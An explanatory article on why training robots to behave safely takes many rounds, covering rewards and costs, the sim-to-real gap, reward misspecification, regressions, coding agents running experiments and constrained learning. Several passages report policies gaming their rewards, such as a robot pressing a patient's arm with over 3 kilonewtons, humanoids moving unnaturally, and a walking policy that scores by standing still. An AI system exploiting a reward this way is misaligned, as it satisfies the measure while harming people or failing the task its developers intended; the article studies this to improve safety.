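# Training robots to behave safely: why it takes many rounds, and how developers test whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations

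## What is being trained when a robot is trained to be safe?

In robot learning, a branch of robotics, a computer works out from data or practice how a robot should move, instead of following steps an engineer wrote in advance. Most robots in use today don't rely on learning. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use, mostly single-purpose machines that spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards the same way every time. Learning becomes useful where the surroundings keep changing, often in places where people walk about.

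The example throughout is an imaginary but ordinary wheeled robot that carries boxes through the aisles of a warehouse. Shelving hides the side passages, and a person may step out of one at any moment. The robot has cameras, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a motor strong enough to hurt someone. Its makers want it to deliver boxes quickly and never run into anyone.

### Policy, reward and cost

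Training changes the robot's policy, which is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of taking a short run of upcoming actions $A_t$ given everything the robot observes at time $t$, written $o_t$. For the warehouse robot, $o_t$ would include the camera images, the scanner's distances, the wheel speeds and the weight of the load. $A_t$ would be the speeds and steering angles for the next half second or so.

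If a robot controlled by such a network stops for people, it does so because the numbers inside the network happen to produce braking when the input resembles a person ahead. The network contains no written rule to stop for people, so developers have to test the robot to find out whether it also brakes for a person who is kneeling or half hidden behind a trolley.

Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers by trial and error. A developer first writes a reward, a number that the learning process tries to make as large as possible over time. The warehouse robot might earn 100 points for each delivered box and lose a fraction of a point for every second that passes. Each run of the policy from start to finish is a rollout, and each rollout takes place in some scenario: this aisle, this load, this person stepping out at this moment. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum

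$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones.

At first the policy's actions are close to random. The learning algorithm collects a batch of rollouts and calculates how much better or worse the results were after each action than the average from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. It discards the batch or reuses it briefly, collects another with the new policy, and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

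Developers can include penalties for unsafe events in the reward, but then the reward for enough extra deliveries can outweigh the penalty for a collision. Many developers therefore record unsafe events in a separate number, called the cost, which might be 1 whenever the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Constrained learning raises the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. With either method, the algorithm learns only from what happened in the rollouts. If nobody stepped out of a side passage during training, the network has not been trained to brake when somebody does.

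### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

A robot learning by trial and error needs a great many attempts. NVIDIA's *The Challenges of Reinforcement Learning*, a lesson from the chip maker's robotics course, estimates that a single training run takes between 10 million and 1 billion data samples, and that tuning one policy can take dozens of runs. A robot recording 50 samples a second would need about 56 hours of non-stop operation to collect 10 million samples, and 231 days to collect 1 billion. Early in training, the robot also behaves erratically, which endangers both it and the people supervising it, and someone has to reset it after every fall or crash.

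Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that physical rollouts seldom include the rare events that may matter most, a problem that more money and patience would not solve. A warehouse robot could drive for weeks without anyone stepping out in front of it at the worst moment, and its developers could not reasonably ask someone to do so repeatedly.

Most of the practice takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move. Many copies of the robot can drive at once, and a simulated person can step into their path ten thousand times without anyone getting hurt. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safe exploration, which means limiting unsafe actions during learning, from safe execution, which means staying within limits once the robot is in use. Simulation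 provides much of the safe exploration, but it doesn't establish whether the robot will be safe in use, because the robot learned how to behave in the simulator.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical robot. It has many small causes. The simulator may use one friction value for the whole floor, while the real floor has dust and patches of oil. Real motors respond a little late, real lenses get dirty, and simulated people tend to walk in a more orderly way than warehouse staff do. A policy that has learned to brake at the last safe moment in simulation will brake too late on a slightly more slippery floor, and developers would not see the problem in its training record.

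In a well-known attempt to cross the gap between simulation and real hardware, OpenAI trained a robot hand called Dactyl in simulation and then ran it on a physical hand. It turned a block in its fingers in 2018 and worked a Rubik's cube in 2019. Song (宋, 2026) recounts in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that the team kept changing the simulator's friction, object masses and other physical settings during training, a technique now called domain randomisation. In the demonstration, the researchers put a glove on the hand, tied some fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe, and it made mistakes but kept going. That is a good result for a hand with a plastic cube, but the mistakes would need a closer look if the machine were among people.

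### Imitation and general AI models

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy, but it is no longer the usual first step for robots that handle objects. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through a task, often by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. Vision-language-action models build on this method. They start as large networks trained on images and text from the web, then learn from robot data to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

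Across the 89 works that Kadam and Parsa reviewed, the default is to fine-tune on demonstrations from the target robot, with reinforcement learning as a later refinement. One such refinement, RECAP, combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts who step in. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. For walking and balance, however, several of the humanoid and legged systems in the survey use a controller trained by reinforcement learning, with a language-driven model for higher-level control.

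Imitation is limited as a way to teach safety because developers mostly collect demonstrations that went well, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Collecting demonstrations that went badly may endanger people and robots. A warehouse robot that has learned only from smooth deliveries has no example of what to do just before a collision.

Since September 2026, general AI models built for language, code and images have been a third contender, because they can now control robots directly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra specifies the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models gave high-level instructions for other software to carry out. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded on 57.1% of a set of 120 simulated tasks, compared with 28.0% for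 the best vision-language-action model it lists. OpenAI has since closed its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, the company's reason was that its general models had proved directly applicable to robots.

Language models' skill at controlling robots remains very uneven across tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid in rooms and lighting they had not practised in. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to the goal without disturbing a package. But together the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Each model had five practice episodes per task and carried forward only the notes and code it had written,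 so only those files improved with practice.

Speed is the harder obstacle for the warehouse robot. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement, and it is far too large to run on board. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 6 metres while the model paused for three seconds. One answer is to divide the work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that plans the steps of a task and hands the movements to a separate vision-language-action model. A fast system, either a small learned policy or a conventional controller, will probably have to do the braking for some time. Reinforcement learning in simulation is good at producing small, fast policies.

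### Physical and semantic safety

Roboticists have traditionally viewed safety narrowly. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states of the robot and its surroundings, such as collisions, falls, dropped objects, and excessive force on a person. Because engineers can describe such a set mathematically, they have spent decades developing methods to keep robots out of it.

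Semantic safety covers harm that a robot can foresee only if it knows what things are and mean. Sinha and colleagues give household examples: a robot brings peanuts to a person with an allergy, gives a one-year-old a whole blueberry, or drops a blanket over a space heater. To foresee the danger in the last case, the robot has to know that heaters get hot and blankets burn, which it can't tell from their shapes and positions alone. Nobody could write out every rule of this kind in advance.

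There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, and Sinha and colleagues place them on a spectrum defined by how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. If the warehouse robot puts a box down on someone's foot, the harm is immediate and can be explained by geometry alone. If it leaves the box in front of a fire door, no sensor registers anything wrong, and the harm comes months later or never. Suppose instead that the robot passes half a metre from a worker at walking pace, which the site's distance rule allows. If the worker is on a ladder, that may be far too close. The danger is still a collision, but the safe distance now depends on recognising a ladder and knowing what happens when something bumps it.

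A spoken or written rule can sometimes be translated into a physical limit. Zhang and colleagues discuss turning "do not exceed 5 N on cable" into a force limit that a controller can enforce, though a person or model still has to recognise the cable. The kind of rule also affects what developers can measure. A contact sensor can log collisions automatically in every rollout, but logging a blocked fire door requires a judge that can take into account what a fire door is for. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods will eventually handle the whole spectrum of safety requirements.

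### What it means for safe behaviour to generalise

Safe behaviour generalises when the rate of harm stays low over all the conditions in which people will use the robot, including conditions that never came up in training. Let $h(c)$ be the probability that a rollout under conditions $c$ harms someone, and $p(c)$ the share of real use that takes place under those conditions. The overall rate of harm is then

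$$H = \sum_c p(c)\, h(c)$$

with $p$ describing the working warehouse, whatever mix of scenarios the developers happened to train on. A low total can still hide a bad case. If one rollout in 10,000 involves a person kneeling at a bottom shelf, and the robot hits that person every time, the case adds only 0.0001 to $H$. The people who stock the bottom shelves would want to see $h$ for kneeling separately.

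Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a robot moves often. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which comes to 100 mistakes daily. Success rates don't measure how many of those mistakes would hurt someone.

Succeeding at a task in new conditions is different from behaving safely in them. A warehouse robot that never leaves its charging dock is harmless but delivers nothing, while another might deliver every box in an unfamiliar building and still hit someone's ankle once a week. Most published tests of generalisation measure task success. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two vision-language-action models, both above 90% on a standard benchmark, fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. That score doesn't show whether the failures were unsafe, because an arm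 that closes on empty air gets the same zero as one that sweeps a glass off the table. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a model that did relatively well at tasks but acted unsafely. GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 public robot policies on a benchmark of 42 tasks, with an average success rate of just 22.48%, but unsafe actions then stopped the trials on a real robot.

How many conditions are there? Even a short list for the warehouse robot gets out of hand.

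| What varies | Range | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | dry concrete to wet or dusty | braking distance |
| Load | empty to full and top-heavy | braking, tipping |
| Lighting | glare to near darkness | how soon the robot detects a person |
| Clothing | bright vest to dark overalls | whether it detects the person at all |
| Robot's speed | crawling to full speed | braking distance, force of impact |
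| Sensor faults | none to a dirty lens or missing images | everything that depends on detection |

Ten values for each of the six factors give a million combinations ($10^6$). Running a one-minute rollout of each would take 694 days without a break, and a seventh factor with ten values, such as how fast the person is walking, would make that ten times as long.

Testing one factor at a time from a standard starting point would need only 55 scenarios, but it would miss failures that occur only when factors combine. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead. The robot covers $vd$ metres during a detection delay of $d$ seconds and then $v^2/(2\mu g)$ metres while braking, where $\mu$ is the friction of the floor and $g$ is gravity. On a dry floor ($\mu = 0.5$) in good light ($d = 0.2$), it stops in 0.81 metres. It needs 1.42 metres on a wet floor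 ($\mu = 0.2$) in good light and 1.41 metres on a dry floor in dim light ($d = 0.5$), so it passes both tests. On a wet floor in dim light, it needs 2.02 metres and hits the person.

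## Why does it take so many rounds of training?

When developers find that their warehouse robot hits people on a wet floor in dim light, they have no line of code to correct, so they change the reward, the simulator or the training scenarios, then train and test again. A full round includes writing a reward, training, testing on a physical robot and working out what went wrong. Many rounds end well before the physical test because the policy already fails in simulation.

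In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, Elle Miller (2026), a doctoral student, describes a first research project that took nearly 7,000 training runs. Miller spent nine months learning the tools and settling on a question, and another nine doing the work and writing the paper. Miller can now work through versions of a new task in a day, so some of the delay came from inexperience.

### One round, from reward to hardware

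A developer may write a first reward in an afternoon, but choosing its numbers is harder. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 100 points per box and loses $P$ points whenever it hits someone. Driving fast, it delivers 60 boxes an hour and hits someone once every 10 hours. Driving carefully, it delivers 50 and hits nobody. The fast policy scores $6{,}000 - 0.1P$ points an hour and the careful one 5,000, so training favours careful driving only if $P$ is above 10,000. If the developer sets $P$ at 1,000, ten times the reward for a box, training will still favour the fast policy and produce a robot that hits people.

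Setting $P$ to a million causes a different problem. An untrained policy steers almost at random, so nearly every trip out of the dock ends in a collision and loses a million points, while staying put loses only the small time penalty. Training therefore pushes the policy towards staying still, and the robot may never complete a delivery and learn that it scores higher. Miller had a milder version of this problem with robot hands that had to bounce a ball or roll balls around in the palm. A penalty of 10 points for each drop interfered with learning. Miller now recommends ending the episode after a drop instead, so that the hand earns nothing more.

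The next stage, training in simulation, used to be the slow part. One physical robot recording 50 samples a second would take 231 days to collect a billion samples. At the same rate, 4,096 simulated robots take about 81 minutes, even if the simulator runs no faster than real time.

Then someone has to look at the result. Miller mainly does this by graphing each part of the reward separately, because the total may not reveal that a robot is collecting points for saving energy while ignoring the task. Watching the robot matters too. One of Miller's policies was supposed to find an object inside a box by touch and lift it out, but it learned to knock the box over.

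The fault may also lie outside the reward, in the learning algorithm or the simulation. Miller struggled for weeks with a basic task before an automatic search showed that the problem was the algorithm's settings, such as how far it adjusts the network at each update. Another time, some of the 512 simulated cameras showed a drastically different picture from the rest because the simulated floor didn't extend far enough.

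Once a policy looks good in simulation, developers test it on a real robot. For the warehouse robot, engineers would load the policy, check the emergency stop, fence off an aisle and pull a padded dummy into the robot's path. After each trial they would have to return everything to its starting position, and wet the floor again if the test required it. Depending on what they see, they may have to go back to almost any earlier step.

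| What the developers see | A likely cause | Where they go back to |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never leaves its dock | A collision penalty too large for early training | The reward |
| It brakes in time in simulation and late on the real floor | Wrong friction or motor delay in the simulator | The simulator |
| It drives on towards a kneeling dummy | No kneeling people in training | The training scenarios |
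| It brakes in some trials and not in others that look identical | Missing camera images or a loose sensor | The robot itself |

Diagnosis is slow because several causes can produce the same failure. A late stop could come from friction, motor delay, a dirty lens or a badly chosen penalty, and engineers may need a separate set of trials to rule out each one.

### Fourteen waves of experiments

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) is an unusually full record of such a process, including failed runs. Khandelwal and Gupta wanted a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints to walk over rough ground at whatever speed it was commanded to. Anthropic's Claude did most of the work as a coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Khandelwal and Gupta chose the broad topics, while Claude changed the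 reward, launched training runs on four graphics processors, stopped unpromising runs and chose what to try next. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 batches, or waves, all in simulation.

In the early waves, the simulator kept freezing partway through runs on rough ground, so a poor score could mean either a poor reward or an unfinished run. Claude tried different starting positions, memory settings and difficulty schedules. Using fewer simulated robots delayed the freezes but didn't prevent them. Claude didn't vary the types of ground one by one until the sixth wave, when it found that runs froze on mixtures containing boxes and stair-like shapes but could finish on smoother bumps and slopes. Some runs still froze after that, and the eleventh wave was the first in which every run finished. Avoiding those shapes meant that the best policies never practised on stairs, which the scores don't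 reflect.

Harsh penalties caused the next failure. In the seventh wave, Claude copied four reward terms from publicly available code and set large penalties for tilting, letting the body leave its proper height, and hard contact. In one of these runs, every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground, and the average reward was −0.85. Khandelwal and Gupta call the results "dead policies". Moderate penalties raised the reward to 65.6, and stronger rewards for an even gait and following commands raised it to 116.3.

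Four waves after the collapse, Claude set the height and tilt penalties back to −10, as in the collapsed run, and this time the robot followed its commands more accurately than before. The later runs also had larger rewards for following commands and a much smaller penalty for contact, which probably explains the difference. At −12, training failed again. A penalty's effect depends on all the other rewards and penalties in the sum, so a developer can't look up a good value for it.

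The total reward could also be misleading. In the thirteenth wave, Claude raised the points for following commands, and the total rose from 153.4 to 174.1. But the robot walked slightly less accurately, with the error in its speed rising from 0.263 to 0.282.

The most instructive failure for safety involved a second type of policy, known as HIM. Like the better policies, it nearly always lasted to the end of the episode without falling, but it did so by standing still. It made no progress over the rough ground, and its speed error stayed above 1.4, while the other type got below 0.3. Counting falls alone would have missed this failure. Khandelwal and Gupta stress that the result concerns their own adaptation of HIM in one project, so it doesn't show that the method fails in general.

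A warehouse robot that waits at its dock would look just as safe, so developers need to count both deliveries and collisions, separately for each kind of scenario. A robot that works well in empty aisles but freezes whenever a person is in view could still have respectable averages for both. Its lack of collisions also wouldn't show how it will behave once an engineer changes the reward to get it moving around people.

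### How people get rewards wrong

A reward can look sensible, work in the first test and still describe the wrong task, which is harder to spot than Claude's dead policies were. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined how often this happens. Of the 24 practitioners the researchers surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour each to write a reward for a very simple game.

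A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

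More than half of them (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that a perfect learner would have done something else in at least some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. Eleven people had therefore written a reward that worked in the easier layout but failed in the harder one, and they would not have found the mistake by testing only in the easier layout.

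One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1 point. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1. This ranking of the four states is reasonable, but the best policy under those numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever. Staying there scores 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, which scores −1 a step.

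Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, which is what the algorithm maximises. It is easy to make the same mistake with the warehouse robot. A designer might try to make it safer by giving it a point for every second it spends at a safe distance from people, but the robot could keep earning points by staying in an empty aisle.

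Participants also overfitted their rewards, choosing ones that suited a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues checked this for the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried, but not submitted, a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one person's earlier reward scored 138,092, while the one they submitted scored 1,031.

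In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learner did with each. They then changed only $\gamma$, the number that sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. A team that changes its algorithm or settings may therefore have to tune its reward function from scratch.

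Professionals with months to spend on a robotics project would catch some of the errors people make in a one-hour puzzle. But their tasks would also be much harder, and they usually wouldn't have an exact score to check the reward against.

### When a language model writes the reward

Since 2023, language models have done part of this work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods, most of which build on a system called Eureka. In Eureka, a language model writes 16 candidate rewards as computer code, and a simulator trains a policy with each. The model then receives statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training, and uses them to write the next batch. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments.

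Eureka still relies on trial and error, but automates it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods with equal amounts of training, and few of them clearly differ. Of 30 design choices that researchers had proposed, only four clearly helped, and those were simple ones such as summarising the feedback. The paper also shows a single round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight candidate rewards passed the initial checks, and nobody could have told them apart without training a policy on each. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

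Better search also finds more ways to score well by doing the wrong thing. In one task from the same comparison, where a robot had to scratch a patient's itching arm, a policy trained on an automatically designed reward scored well on the benchmark's own measure but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On two other tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper, but two hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot scored comparably, which supports the raters' judgment.

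Watching videos doesn't reliably catch such cases. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for simple arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for tasks with patients (0.36), because video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. A language model grading the same video will probably have the same problem. For robots that touch people, developers need to record the forces and include them in the reward or a separate cost function.

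Some failures appear only on hardware. Li and colleagues describe DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka. Its developers tried a reward from Eureka on a real four-legged robot. The reward had been good enough in simulation, but the real robot didn't walk at all. A policy can raise its simulated score by straining the motors, so DrEureka adds a safety instruction for the language model that writes the reward. With the new reward, the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second. When the language model also chose how widely to vary the simulator's physics during training, the best policy reached 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a design by human experts.

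### Fixes that break something else

A better reward also changes behaviour that its developers didn't intend to change. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second, with a detection delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs 1.07 metres to stop, so it hits a person who steps out 1 metre ahead. The developers train a new version that brakes as hard as a dry floor allows, at 4.9 metres per second squared. It stops in 0.81 metres and passes the test with the dummy. But a stack of boxes whose centre of gravity is 1.5 times as high as the stack is deep tips over when the robot brakes harder than about 3.3 metres per second squared. Tall loads that the old version carried safely now fall towards the person the robot has stopped for.

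Engineers call it a regression when a behaviour that worked in one version fails in a later one. Neural networks are prone to regressions because the same numbers inside the network control the robot's responses to a standing person, a kneeling person and a trolley. Adjusting them to change one response also changes the others, usually slightly but occasionally a lot. New behaviour also takes the robot into new situations. If it learns to slow down near doors, it will spend more time in doorways, where it may have had little practice.

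Regressions happen even where a robot's skills are separate pieces of code. Li and colleagues describe a system whose coding agent took a routine for putting objects into a microwave and extended it to every fixture in the kitchen. The change passed its own check, but in the next full evaluation the robot succeeded 79 fewer times on tasks that involved placing an object on a stove. Those successes returned when the developers undid the change. In another system, the success rate for putting a coffee pot on a stove fell from 0.68 to 0.26 as the robot's library of skills grew, although the average over all tasks went up.

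A little arithmetic shows what this does to the number of rounds. Say a policy has $N$ known faults and each fix creates, on average, $b$ new ones. The developers will need

$$N + Nb + Nb^2 + \dots = \frac{N}{1-b}$$

fixes in all. With 30 faults and one new fault for every two fixes, that makes 60. At four new faults for every five fixes it makes 150, and if each fix creates one new fault or more, the work never ends. Li and colleagues describe something close to this last case, in which an agent spent 123 rounds improving a simulated kitchen robot. It accepted 57 changes, people made 113 repairs to the surrounding tools, and the robot never once completed its target task in 486 rollouts.

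Developers try to reduce $b$ in two ways. The first is to keep examples from earlier rounds in the training data. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes a system in which an agent takes an observed failure, creates variations of it in the simulator, and collects examples of successful recovery. Each round of training uses the new recoveries and those from all earlier rounds.

The other way is to test every new version on the old scenarios and reject it if its performance on them has dropped too much. *Kintsugi* (2026), which has a language model repair a robot's written rules, reports repairs that made a task work from one starting arrangement but fail from another. The system accepted a repair only if the evidence showed both an improvement and no loss on older cases. A robot may also fail a task by chance that it would pass on another try with the same policy, so *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through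 Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) repeats an apparently lost case twice before counting it as lost.

These checks have to be large enough, because a small test lets through revisions that did well by luck. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot-controlling model, with 100 rollouts per round. When the agent accepted every revision, success in training rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 34% by the eighth round. When it kept only revisions that beat the current version on the same cases, success on held-out cases rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. With 5 rollouts per round instead of 100, the final version scored 47%, worse than where it started.

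Retesting takes much more time and money on hardware than in simulation. The old hardware results apply only to the previous policy, so strictly speaking the developers have to repeat the hardware tests for each release. That may take a few hundred trials for common failures, but for rare hazards it takes far more than anyone can run.

### What coding agents have made faster

Computers increasingly do this work by themselves, so the delay may soon disappear. Khandelwal and Gupta point out that by 2022 researchers had already trained walking policies in minutes by running thousands of simulated robots on graphics processors. In their own project, a coding agent did most of the engineering between runs, although they had no human team to compare it with.

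Coding agents have also begun to run experiments on real robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used eight stations, each with a two-armed robot and its own agent. For each task, people first helped the agents build limits on how the robot may move, a program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded, and a routine that puts the objects back afterwards. The agents then worked alone, reading the research literature, rewriting the training code, running the robots and studying the logs, until the robots could push a block into place, insert pins into 4-millimetre holes and cut a zip tie with a 99% success rate.

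Adding robots helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from one robot to eight made the work roughly two and a half times as fast. The time for the block-pushing task fell from about five hours to two, and for the pins from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and in larger fleets the agents spent more of their time reading about one another's work.

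All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved the block-pushing task in a simulator, two of them within about two hours, but two of the three failed on the physical robot. Stronger models have come out since, so that score is probably out of date. Physical robots are still harder to work with than simulated ones, though, because friction and contact vary from one trial and one robot to the next.

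For the 99% figure, Xiao and colleagues count a rollout as successful if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of retries, in this case eight. That is a fair measure for putting pins in holes, where a miss wastes only a few seconds. It would be a poor measure of whether a warehouse robot avoids hitting people, because succeeding on a later try doesn't undo an injury.

Automatic resets made this speed possible, and they work best for tasks like these. An arm can pull a pin out and start again, but when a robot tips its load over a dummy, people have to clear up. In simulation, resetting takes no work, and agents use it heavily. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra's success rate on simulated robot tasks rose from 28% to 53% when it could return to saved moments without limit, which no physical robot can do.

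In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured what the physical part of the loop requires. They asked coding agents to design small machines from plastic construction parts, motors and 3D-printed pieces that could cross obstacles such as steps, gaps and a rope. The machines follow a fixed sequence of motor commands and do not learn, so the study is more about the loop of design and testing than about policies. But the researchers ran that loop with current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and built every design that passed a task in simulation.

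Nehme and colleagues first based their simulator on published data about the parts. None of the 15 designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped and joints pulled apart. One type of connecting pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the 24.5 used in the simulator. An agent then asked for measurements, compared videos of real and simulated runs, and corrected the simulator. After that, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality, ranging from 77% at the easiest level to 42% at the hardest.

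Next, the agents watched videos of their machines failing. One saw its machine's spoked wheels spin against a ridge, so it lowered the friction in its simulator from 0.39 to 0.30. The simulated machine then got stuck in the same way, and the agent designed new wheels. One round of corrections reduced the failures at the two easier levels from 18 to 5. This is strong evidence that agents can now do much of the diagnosis, though each redesign only had to cross the course where the previous design had failed.

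The agents ran 16,427 simulations during the project. People built 135 machines by hand, and building, repairing and testing them took an estimated 240 hours, or 1.8 hours per machine. The agents learned things from real failures that no number of further simulations would have taught them, but a person had to build each machine before it could be tested.

### A time budget for one round

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe one training round that reaches testing on the physical warehouse robot, with 300 trials of four minutes each, including the reset.

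| Stage | Engineers alone (hours) | With coding agents (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the reward and simulator | 8 | 0.5 |
| Train in simulation | 4 | 4 |
| Inspect the new behaviour | 6 | 1 |
| Repeat old scenarios in simulation | 2 | 2 |
| Load the policy and check the robot | 4 | 4 |
| Run 300 hardware trials | 20 | 20 |
| Diagnose the failures | 16 | 3 |
| **Total** | **60** | **34.5** |

The agents cut the round from 60 hours to 34.5. Work on the physical robot takes 24 hours in both columns, so its share grows from 40% to 70%. Even if every other stage took no time, the round would be only 2.5 times as fast as it was without agents. If eight robots ran the trials two and a half times as fast as one, as in the block-pushing task, the round would shorten further, to 22.5 hours, provided that the company had eight free aisles and people to watch the robots.

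With a single robot, 20 such rounds would need 480 hours of hardware work, or 12 weeks of eight-hour days. Developers can shorten this by running more of the rounds in simulation, which takes very little work now that they have agents. This saves time only if the simulator is accurate. Each extra simulated round gives the policy another chance to adapt to the simulator's mistakes, and Nehme and colleagues' first 15 machines had all passed in simulation.

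## How can a robot learn by trial and error without doing harm as it learns?

If the warehouse robot practises on the real floor, it can't pick up errors from a simulator, but any collisions are real. Learning algorithms find better actions by randomly varying the current ones and comparing the results. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that random actions can make a robot break limits it should never break.

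Robots fail many times as they learn, but in simulation these failures do no harm. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It fell 17,458 times on average. Spending one minute picking up and checking a real robot after each fall would take 291 hours, and the robot would probably break before then.

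### Putting a limit on cost

The formal name for the problem in constrained learning is a constrained Markov decision process. The aim is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit.

Many methods turn the limit back into a penalty, but the algorithm sets the size of the penalty, which developers otherwise have to tune by hand. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and the policy learns to maximise $J_R - \lambda J_C$. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

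$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the limit. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall once the policy becomes cautious.

In the earlier example, fast driving leads to 0.1 collisions an hour, and careful driving scores higher once the penalty for a collision exceeds 10,000 points. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 hours ($d = 0.01$ an hour) and $\eta$ is 60,000.

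| Batch | $\lambda$ during the batch | Driving that scores higher | Collisions per hour | $\lambda$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 0.1 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 5,400 | fast | 0.1 | 10,800 |
| 3 | 10,800 | careful | 0 | 10,200 |
| 4 | 10,200 | careful | 0 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 9,600 | fast | 0.1 | 15,000 |
| 6 to 14 | 15,000 falling to 10,200 | careful | 0 | 9,600 |

From then on the pattern repeats, with one fast batch in every ten. The long-run average is exactly 0.01 collisions an hour, which meets the limit. But in every fast batch the robot hits people at ten times the permitted rate. It also does so in the first two batches, before the penalty has had time to rise.

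Real policies change gradually instead of flipping between two styles, which makes the swings smoother but doesn't remove them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the usual update adds up past errors, so it reacts late and overshoots. They added terms that respond to the current excess over the safety limit and to how fast that excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings further with a more elaborate controller, so far only in simulation. A high starting penalty weight would protect people in the first batches, but like an oversized collision penalty, it could also teach the robot to stay in its dock.

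The algorithm also has to estimate $J_C$ from a limited number of rollouts. If each batch lasted five hours, about 61% of batches of fast driving would have no collisions, and the algorithm would lower the collision penalty after each of those.

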